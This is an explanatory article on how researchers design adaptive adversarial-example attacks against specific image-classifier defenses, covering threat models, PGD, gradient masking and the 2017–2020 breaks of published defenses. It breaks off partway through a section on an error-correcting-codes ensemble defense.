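# How to tailor an attack to a specific adversarial defense

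## Adversarial examples, defenses and what counts as a break

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In a common illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but gives a different answer after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see (*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, 2026, also uses this example). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave an early report of the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found their perturbations by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

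A defense is a change to the model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. Defenses are hard to test because an attack can fail either because the defense works or because the attack was the wrong one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) warns that researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, so an off-the-shelf attack may well fail against a new defense that is not robust at all. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically against one defense after every detail of that defense is fixed.

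### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may change and knows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder in principle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a convention in which attack papers report targeted results and defense papers report untargeted ones, because in each case that is harder to show. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many closely related classes, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

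The attacker usually has to keep a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ within a limit, where $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the altered one. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the common choices of norm. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The limit is called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$.

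Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all pixel values at once, each by up to eight brightness levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses this as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small color images in ten classes. The leaderboard also uses an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. When the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the $L_2$ budget is the tighter of the two, allowing a change of only about 2.3/255 to each value.

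These values are small so that the true label stays the same. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn any image into a uniform gray square, and no classifier could do better than guessing. Real attackers don't have to stay within any norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but argue that a model that fails even under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

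Most work on tailored attacks assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model, its weights, the defense and the probabilities behind any random choices the defense makes, but not the outcomes of future draws. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small secret is public. Carlini and colleagues ask that such a secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness meets these requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

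Carlini and Wagner also tested detectors against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, one unaware that a defense exists, to show that some defenses failed even then. Other researchers later cited their paper in support of that threat model, and the 2019 guidelines record that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having been clearer. Athalye and colleagues also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to make instead of one.

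### Logits, loss and projected gradient descent

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. An attacker needs a single number that rises as the model gets worse, and usually starts with the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Suppose three classes have logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the first is correct. Then $p_y$ is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.0, $p_y$ falls to 0.33, the loss rises to 1.10, and the predicted label changes to the second class. Attackers can also use other losses, such as the margin loss (a wrong class's logit minus the true class's), and the choice matters a great deal when the model has a defense.

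Projected gradient descent, or PGD, raises the loss in repeated small steps and returns to the perturbation budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. For an $L_\infty$ budget the update is

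$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

$\nabla_{x_i} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full step. Under $L_2$, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its length. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class rather than raising it for the true class.

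With a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314), a pixel that starts at 0.500 can take any value between 0.4686 and 0.5314. If each step is 2/255 (about 0.0078) and the gradient is positive every time, the pixel moves to 0.5078, 0.5157, 0.5235 and then 0.5314, the edge of the budget. A fifth step would take it to 0.5392, but the projection returns it to 0.5314. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back to 0.5235. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point inside the budget rather than at the original image, and attackers often repeat the run from several such points.

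Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if no perturbation within the budget fools the model, but checking this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Any actual attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack lowers that bound toward the true value. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unmodified images, 56.1% against a single large gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

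When an evaluator runs several attacks, an input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy is 60% if they succeed on the same images and 20% if there is no overlap.

### What defenses change

Defenses differ in which part of the system they alter, and this largely decides what a tailored attack has to deal with.

| What changes | Example | How it works |
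| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Adversarial training | The network learns from adversarial examples that PGD produces during training |
| Input preprocessing | JPEG compression | Compression in front of the classifier should wipe out fine pixel changes |
| Architecture | k-Winners-Take-All | Each layer passes on its k largest values and sets the rest to zero |
| Ensembles | Ensemble Diversity | Several networks classify the input together |
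| Randomness | Random resizing and padding | Each image gets a random size and random borders before classification |
| Detection | The Odds are Odd | The system adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits shift too much |

Athalye and colleagues or Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every example in the table except adversarial training. Its training objective contains the attack:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

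where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The result is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so standard attacks work on it about as well as they ever will. Many other defenses lack that property. RobustBench at its launch excluded models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimization loop while classifying, because Croce and colleagues knew of no standardized attack that evaluates them reliably. For those an evaluator has to build the attack by hand.

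A defense with a detector can also reject inputs, so an attack on it succeeds only if the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector accepts it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formalizes this and adds a condition on clean inputs. The defense is robust on an input $x$ only if it classifies $x$ itself correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within the perturbation budget around $x$. Without the condition on clean inputs, a detector that rejects everything would count as perfectly robust.

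Adjusting the rejection threshold is a weaker form of the same trick, so detection rates are meaningful only at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. A detector that rejects adversarial examples no more often than normal inputs is useless, whatever its detection rate. Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on CIFAR-10 that other researchers had proposed after testing them on simpler data. Catching 70% of the adversarial examples required a false-positive rate of 40%, even though the attacker was not trying to evade detection.

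### Gradient masking

PGD needs gradients that guide it toward adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a defense's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an undefended network whose logits are rounded extremely finely. The rounding barely changes the predictions or the adversarial examples, but it turns the output into a step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

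Suppose that near $x = 0.500$ a logit equals $3x$, rounded to the nearest 0.001. Its gradient is zero, so PGD does not move $x$. A finite-difference estimate can still recover the slope because it uses only the logit's values. The logit is 1.530 at 0.510 and 1.470 at 0.490, and dividing the difference by the distance between the points gives 0.060/0.020 = 3. The points must be far enough apart, because at 0.5001 and 0.4999 both values round to 1.500 and the estimate is zero again. The method also takes many evaluations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the simplest version needs two evaluations for each, or 6,144 per gradient estimate.

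Defenders often mask gradients by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients* sorts the causes that lie in a defense's design into non-differentiable or numerically unstable operations, randomness, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. Attackers handle the first type with BPDA, which runs the real component forwards and a differentiable stand-in backwards. They handle randomness with EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws. Ordinary training can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers that became so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The limits of floating-point arithmetic then made the gradients vanish, so the models looked more robust than they were.

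One sign that a white-box attack is failing is that a black-box attack beats it. This should never happen, because white-box attackers can do everything that black-box attackers can (those who only query the model or attack a substitute). *Keep It Real* (2025) contains an example. The defense runs each image through a compression model called Hyperprior before classifying it, and accuracy without an attack was 78.73%. White-box PGD left accuracy at 78.84%, which on its own would have made the defense look nearly perfect. But black-box PGD lowered accuracy to 48.76%, and a BPDA attack with a trained network as the stand-in lowered it to 0.98%.

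Athalye and colleagues list other such symptoms: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search does not, a larger perturbation budget does not increase success, and the attack fails on some inputs even with an unlimited budget. The last is a sure sign that something is wrong with the attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class.

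### What counts as a break

A break is a demonstration that a defense's robust accuracy is well below the claimed figure under the defense's own threat model. For example, if the designers claim robustness to $L_2$ perturbations of norm up to 1.5, adversarial examples with an $L_\infty$ norm below 0.1 may be interesting and may even show that the defense has little practical use. But Carlini and colleagues do not count them as a break, because the designers did not claim robustness to $L_\infty$ perturbations.

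An attack can break a defense without reducing its robust accuracy to 0%. The natural comparison is the undefended model or, if the defense builds on another one, the base model without the addition. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is a good deal better than an undefended network would manage but worse than the roughly 50% that adversarial training alone gave at the same budget. Adding the encoding had therefore made the base model less robust. When the encoding was used without adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under the new one, no better than a standard network.

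There is no agreed threshold for how far accuracy must fall below the claim to count as "well below". In 2021, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, and 66.56% after the model's designers added a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class in turn. A drop that small refines the estimate and wouldn't count as a break, but a fall from 80% to 30% would.

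*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at the same budget would be a jump of about fifteen points, so readers are likely to suspect a weak attack before they credit the defense.

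Detectors have no benchmark as well established as the one for classifiers, but Tramèr showed how to compare them with classifiers. Given a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$, one can build a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts, and copies that label. If the input was perturbed by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search will succeed, because the clean original is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where a robust detector gives every accepted input the right label. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. In 2021, the best known figure for a classifier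 at 4/255, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers had claimed this. The argument doesn't break a detector by itself, because it produces no adversarial examples, but attackers had already broken many of the 14.

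## How the tactics were distilled from breaks between 2017 and 2020

Researchers worked out how to tailor attacks mainly by breaking published defenses, and four papers from 2017 to 2020 record most of what they learned. Nicholas Carlini co-authored all four, and each later paper shares at least two authors with the one before it. The tactics therefore come largely from one small group, and each later paper took up a problem that the previous one had left open.

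### 2017: a loss for each detector

Attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had gone badly, so by 2017 several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner examined the ten methods in the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Three methods trained a second neural network to recognize adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most. Two ran other statistical tests, and the last two blurred the image or randomized the network, relying on adversarial examples being less stable than normal inputs. Seven of the ten had no released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

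They started from an attack they had published earlier that year, usually called C&W. Whereas PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a fixed budget, C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen target class $t$. It minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is the highest of the other logits minus the target's logit. If the target's logit is 3.0 and the highest other is 5.0, the second term is 2.0, and the attack can still lower it. The term stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ sets how confident the network has to be in the wrong answer. The attacker finds the constant $c$ by binary search, because too small a value leaves the label unchanged and too large a value makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

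To tailor this attack to a detector, Carlini and Wagner rewrote the second term so that it was low only when the classifier chose the target class and the detector accepted the input. When the detector was a separate network, they merged it with the classifier into one function with an extra class for "adversarial" and ran C&W on that function.

The same recipe failed on a detector that randomly switches off neurons (dropout) and rejects inputs when the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to its uncertainty score, which uses probabilities rather than logits. Probabilities can change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, so no single value of $c$ balanced the two terms. They dropped the merged function and instead averaged the ordinary C&W loss over several copies of the network, each with its random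 choices frozen. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so stopping at the first loss would have made the defense look fairly good when it wasn't.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Against tailored attacks, Carlini and Wagner report that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. They measured robustness by how much an image had to change before the attack succeeded, so their results can't be compared directly with the robust accuracies in later studies. Two of the bypassed detectors still forced changes that were large enough, or nearly so, for people to notice on MNIST, a collection of small gray images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner call the dropout detector the only one they did not completely break, although their adversarial examples for it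 on CIFAR-10 still looked like the originals.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether an attacker needs the detector's exact parameters. They split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and attacked the second model using only their knowledge of the first. For one of the retraining defenses, this worked 98% of the time with perturbations only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed on an undefended model, so keeping the parameters secret would have helped that defense very little.

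Later work kept the idea that the attacker's loss should describe the particular defense, and that the obvious loss may be a bad one. Carlini and Wagner didn't offer a general method for finding a good one.

### 2018: three ways for gradients to fail

A well-chosen loss helps little if its gradient is wrong, and a year later wrong gradients had become the main obstacle. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Including every paper that met this criterion left them little room to pick out weak defenses. The criterion excluded two defenses with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

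Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, the name Athalye and colleagues gave to gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Their attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict their designers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues named the three causes described earlier and gave a remedy for each. BPDA handles shattered gradients (missing or incorrect ones), EOT handles stochastic gradients, and reparameterization handles vanishing or exploding gradients, which occur when the defense runs a long loop before it classifies. To reparameterize, the attacker writes the input as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only inputs that the loop leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$ without differentiating through the loop.

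In practice, attacks did not always use the remedy matched to the problem. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against both defenses in the vanishing-gradient group. Their only partial break was against one of these defenses. Its loop was too imprecise to return reparameterized inputs unchanged, so they relied on BPDA, which succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

Athalye and colleagues also explained when an attack counts as adaptive. If designers change a defense after testing it, the old test no longer counts, and someone has to attack the new version with full knowledge of the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a model's final test on held-out data. A defense's designer has to argue that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack is enough to refute the defense.

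BPDA and EOT gave other researchers reusable tools. An unplanned effect was that designers began to run them on their own defenses and call the result an adaptive evaluation.

### 2019: guidelines

Few researchers checked these evaluations. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-examined earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Checking was also slow because designers had released complete source code for only four of the nine ICLR defenses. According to the guidelines, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

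The 2019 guidelines were meant to get designers to do more of this work themselves. Nine researchers wrote the February 2019 version, including people who had built defenses and people who had broken them, and they planned to keep revising it. They describe robustness as a negative goal, because a designer has to show that no attack works, and no finite set of experiments can show that. The best available evidence is that a serious attempt to break the defense has failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to act as attackers once the design is finished, work out which attacks could defeat it, and show that each one fails. When an attack fails, the designer should first suspect a mistake in the attack, since such mistakes are common and hard to notice.

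A checklist follows, in three tiers: flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, pitfalls that apply to many defenses, and pitfalls that apply to a few. The first tier requires, for example, that the attack have access to the entire defense from input to output and use a loss that suits the defense. Under the last tier, evaluators should test a new attack on a defense that others have already broken, or on a deliberately weak model, before relying on it, because it is easy to write an attack that would fail against anything. Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have exposed the problem in several flawed evaluations they knew of.

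They also warn against trusting the list, and its first item is not to follow it mindlessly. A useless defense could pass every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy all of them. A list of past mistakes can show that an evaluation is poor, but it gives limited help to someone who doesn't know how to attack a new defense.

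### 2020: the process on record

Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures are rough. The first two seem to describe small samples rather than the whole literature, because Tramèr and colleagues cite the studies of ten detectors and nine ICLR defenses for them. Of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, ten came from papers with an explicit adaptive analysis. The trend is still clear enough, and it raised the question of whether the newer defenses were any better.

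Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses. They substantially reduced the accuracy that each paper had claimed or, for the one audio defense, fooled the detector every time with perturbations barely larger than those needed against an undefended system. Most of the thirteen added no robustness over a baseline model. Before publication, the team contacted the designers of every defense. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

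Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, and that clearly illustrated some idea. If they expected two defenses to fail for the same reason, they kept only one. They report every defense they originally selected, so their perfect success rate doesn't come from dropping the hard cases. But because they chose the sample for variety, that rate doesn't estimate how many published defenses would fail. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers also had concerns about the selection and were divided at first, before they agreed to accept the paper.

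The 2018 study had to develop BPDA, but Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques in 2020. They concluded that the original evaluations had failed because of poor methodology, not a lack of suitable techniques. One ensemble of networks lost most of its claimed accuracy when they ran PGD with a larger step size and more steps. The original evaluation of another defense, which mixes each input with random images, averaged the results of several attacks that had each failed. Averaging the gradients within a single attack instead reduced accuracy to about that of the undefended base model.

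Competent researchers may have missed this because, as Tramèr and colleagues often saw, designers would take an attack that had broken an earlier defense and run it on the new one with little thought about what should change. Tramèr's group suspects that papers about breaks contributed to this habit, because they usually present only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how anybody thought of it or which other ideas failed.

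They therefore recorded each evaluation in chronological order: what they suspected after reading the paper and the code, what they tried, what went wrong and what finally worked. Against a classifier built from generative models, they first tried to minimize the detector's statistic, which was slow and didn't work. They then matched the network's internal values to those of a normal image from another class, which worked, and only afterwards noticed a much simpler version of the same attack. Against ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, they replaced a crude use of BPDA with a more exact one and got slightly worse results. Because a finished attack looks more obvious than it was, these failed attempts are probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone learning to design attacks.

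### The themes

Tramèr and colleagues summarize their evaluations with one overarching theme and six narrower ones. The last column shows how many defenses they link to each theme.

| Theme | What it asks for | Defenses (of 13) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strive for simplicity | Stay close to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and add complexity only when that fails | 13 |
| Attack the full defense | Include every component that gradients can pass through, especially preprocessing, and avoid unnecessary loss terms | 7 |
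| Target the important parts | Look for the one or two components whose failure is enough to defeat the defense | 6 |
| Adapt the objective | Choose the goal that is easiest to optimize, such as each wrong class in turn or the internal features of a normal image | 6 |
| Make the loss consistent | Ensure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Vary the search | Try different algorithms and settings, including algorithms that use only scores or labels | 5 |
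| Train against a strong attack | In a defense with adversarial training, generate the training examples with an attack that works on that defense | 3 |

Each of the six narrower themes applies to at most seven of the thirteen defenses, and eleven defenses illustrate at least two of these themes. This fits the study's conclusions that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

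Simple attacks are useful mostly because mistakes in them are easier to find. When plain gradient descent on a one-term loss fails, there are only a few possible reasons, and the attacker can check them one at a time. The designers of one detector tested it with a loss of four terms, some of them non-differentiable, and when that attack failed, it was hard to tell why. Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector by making a high-confidence adversarial example and then searching the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both of the detector's checks.

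Attacking the full defense and targeting its important parts address different mistakes. If an attack leaves out a preprocessing step, that step may repair the images the attack produces, so the attack has to include everything that affects the final decision. But a defense may add up several scores when only one differs much between classes, and targeting all of them makes the attack harder to optimize for no benefit. The attacker can target that one score and then test the result against the complete defense.

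The theme about training is aimed more at designers than at attackers. If an added component makes the training attack fail, the network isn't trained on the harder examples and doesn't learn to resist them. Thermometer encoding had already shown this effect in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues found it again. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 50.0% robust accuracy for its adversarially trained version, which fell to 0.16%. The adversarially trained ME-Net fell to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone kept more than 40%. For an attacker, this suggests that a defense combining a new component with adversarial training may well be weaker than adversarial training alone.

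Tramèr and colleagues don't treat the themes as strict rules, and they knowingly broke one when attacking EMPIR, a 2020 defense in which three networks vote on the label. Their attack targeted the average of the three networks' probabilities. This is not a consistent loss, because fooling two networks is enough for a majority, but the attack may put effort into fooling the third. They decided to test this simple version before designing a better one, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

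### Why old attacks make poor templates

Tramèr and colleagues describe thirteen successful attacks in detail, but ask readers not to run all thirteen on the next defense, because for any attack, somebody can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They call this an informal "no-free-lunch theorem."

They give no proof, but the rounded logits from the discussion of gradient masking show how such a construction works. The rounding stops PGD, so the attacker switches to finite differences, estimating the slope from the outputs at two points. A designer who knows how far apart those points are can round a little more coarsely, so that both usually give the same value and the estimated slope is zero. The attacker can then move the points further apart, and the designer can round more coarsely again. Each version of the defense stops the attack it was built to stop, but none makes the network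 robust.

The claim is that every attack has some weak defense that stops it, not that some defense stops every attack or that no defense can be robust. This limits what an evaluator can learn from a fixed set of attacks. If an old attack succeeds, the defense is broken, but if it fails, the defense may just be one of the weak ones that stop it. Designers who keep adjusting a defense until the standard attacks fail are in effect searching for such a defense, even if they don't intend to.

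Old attacks are still worth running. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying those that defeated similar defenses, and note that unmodified existing attacks have broken many defenses. Tramèr and colleagues accept them as a sanity check, but suggest moving the results to an appendix so that the main evaluation consists of attacks designed for the specific defense.

### The order of work

The listed themes imply an order because some choices depend on others. The attacker starts by reading the paper and the code and writing down reasons why the designers' own evaluation might have missed something. These suspicions help the attacker decide which components the attack has to include and which of them deserves the most effort. The attacker then needs usable gradients through those components, averaged over random draws if there is randomness. The loss comes next, since it has to describe a decision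 made by particular components. The search comes last because the right algorithm depends on how the loss behaves.

Few attacks work on the first try. Tramèr and colleagues describe a loop in which they built a loss, chose a way to optimize it, and repeated both steps using what they learned from the failed attempt. The behavior of the loss usually shows which step to revise. If the loss rises steadily but the defense still gives the right answer, the loss probably doesn't describe success properly, and a better search won't help. If the loss hardly rises, the fault is more likely in the gradients or the search. Running a gradient-free search on the same loss can help distinguish between these two. If it does better, the gradients are likely at fault.

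## Reading the defense and checking its code for errors

In the first working session, an attacker should write pseudocode for what the defense does to a single input and list hypotheses about why earlier attacks failed against it. Most of this work comes before running any attack.

### What happens to one input

Papers about defenses often spend many pages on motivation, training and theory. A white-box attacker already has the trained model, so what matters most is inference, the computation that turns a new input into a label. For example, the Max-Mahalanobis center defense (MMC), published in 2020, has a complicated training procedure and comes with many proofs, but its inference fits on one line. A network $g$ turns the image into a list of features, each class $i$ has a fixed target point $\mu_i$, and the defense picks the class with the nearest target:

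$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

Tramèr and colleagues found most of the theory unrelated to the defense itself, and they say evaluators don't always need to understand it. The training loss is still useful to know, because whenever designers replace the usual one, Tramèr's group starts from the hypothesis that the cross-entropy loss will work badly in an attack on the resulting model.

A generative classifier from 2019 takes longer to write down. Its designers derived it from the theory of variational autoencoders, networks that encode an input as a random vector and then decode that vector. Tramèr and colleagues skipped the derivation and wrote out the algorithm they found in the source code, which goes roughly as follows:

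```
for each class k:
    mean, spread = encoder(x, k)
    repeat 10 times:
        v = random vector with this mean and spread
        x* = decoder1(v)        # reconstructed input
        y* = decoder2(v)        # reconstructed label
        score = - |x - x*|^2 - cross_entropy(y*, k)
                + log_prior(v) - log_posterior(v)
    logit[k] = log(average of exp(score))
answer = class with the largest logit, unless the detector rejects x
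```

An attacker can use this to list the defense's components: an encoder, two decoders, four terms in each score, random draws, a chain of exponentials and logarithms, and a detector. Any of these might have made the published attacks fail, so the attacker records each one as a hypothesis.

### Why the code comes before the theory

Carlini and colleagues call the source code the definitive reference for a defense, partly because conference papers are often too short to specify every detail. Papers can also be inconsistent. The paper on Mixup Inference, a defense that mixes each input with random images, described one adaptive attack in the main text and a different one in the appendix. Tramèr and colleagues had to read the code to learn that the designers had run the weaker of the two.

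Reading the code can also rule out a suspected problem. EMPIR, the defense in which three networks vote, uses low-precision networks, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that these blocked the gradients. They then found that the designers' code already included a BPDA-style gradient estimate, so they expected plain gradient descent on the whole ensemble to work, and it did.

Released code sometimes differs from the code that produced the published results, so an attacker should first run it and check that the accuracy on clean images and the result of the designers' own attack match the paper. If both do, the attacker is probably working on the right system. Tramèr and colleagues began this way with ME-Net, the defense that deletes and reconstructs pixels, and got figures consistent with the published ones. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to supply a simple script that runs the full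 defense on one input, because designers tend to write their evaluation code for speed. If there is no such script, writing one is a good first task.

### The list of hypotheses

A hypothesis is useful if it is easy to test. The table lists five hypotheses that Tramèr and colleagues formed while reading, each with an easy first test.

| Defense | What they noticed | Hypothesis | First test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
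| MMC | The largest logit is near 0 and the others are near −200 | Cross-entropy works badly with such extreme logits | Divide the logits by a large constant |
| Generative classifier | Each score adds up four terms | One term matters much more than the rest | Compare each term across classes |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | The claimed robustness exceeds that of people | The designers never attacked through the preprocessing | Include the preprocessing in the attack |
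| EMPIR | Low-precision networks may block gradients | The attack had no usable gradient | Look for a stand-in gradient in the code |
| Temporal Dependency | The attack sometimes fails with no limit on the perturbation | The attack contains an error | Write the attack again from its description |

For MMC, dividing the logits cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%, which was far from a complete break. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so it should not have helped the attack. The improvement suggested that the attack's loss function was the problem, so Tramèr and colleagues designed a new one.

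The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses an image and reconstructs it before classification. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels, although earlier research found that changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. A claim like this goes on the list even if nothing in the design explains it.

The first attack should be the simplest one that includes the whole defense, usually PGD with a standard loss, because its failures are the easiest to diagnose. Recording the loss, the gradient's size and the distance from the original image at every step helps identify faults. An exactly zero gradient suggests rounding or saturation, and a loss that falls when the attack should be raising it suggests a sign error. If the distance exceeds the budget, the projection is wrong.

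If the simple attack fails for no clear reason, the attacker can simplify the target too. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding a defense's random choices constant, or removing only its protective components. An attack that still fails on the simplified model is probably faulty, and the attacker should repair it before returning to the full defense.

### Where errors occur

Some hypotheses on the list should be about mistakes that can make a weak defense look strong. A bug in the defense makes it behave differently from how its designers intended. A bug in the attack doesn't change the defense but makes the measurement of its robustness unreliable. A numerical fault can occur even when the formulas are correct, because the computer's limited precision destroys the gradient.

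Temporal Dependency, a defense that detects adversarial audio, shows that a reader can discover a bug in an attack without seeing the code. The detector transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. Its designers tested an adaptive attack that looked almost identical to the one Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which is a sure sign of an error in the attack. The designers had not released their attack code, so Tramèr and colleagues could not look for the error. They rewrote the attack from the paper's description, and their version always succeeded.

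The same mistake can also affect both a defense and the attack used to test it. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which proposed a detector in 2019, left the sign operator out of PGD both in its attack and in the detector, which runs PGD as one of its checks.

### The error-correcting codes defense

Numerical faults are easy to miss because each line of code can look correct, as in a 2019 ensemble defense that uses error-correcting codes. The defense gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trains one network to predict each digit. It then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the networks' combined output. This design was meant to force an attacker to fool many networks with different tasks at once.

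The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can beat the roughly 10% accuracy of guessing. They had plotted accuracy against the budget and taken the rapid fall as evidence that the defense did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same plot that it did, because the curve never reached zero.

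There was an explanation in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To combine the outputs, the program took a logarithm and applied softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues say this effectively computes $\log(\exp(y))$, which should equal $y$ but is numerically unstable.

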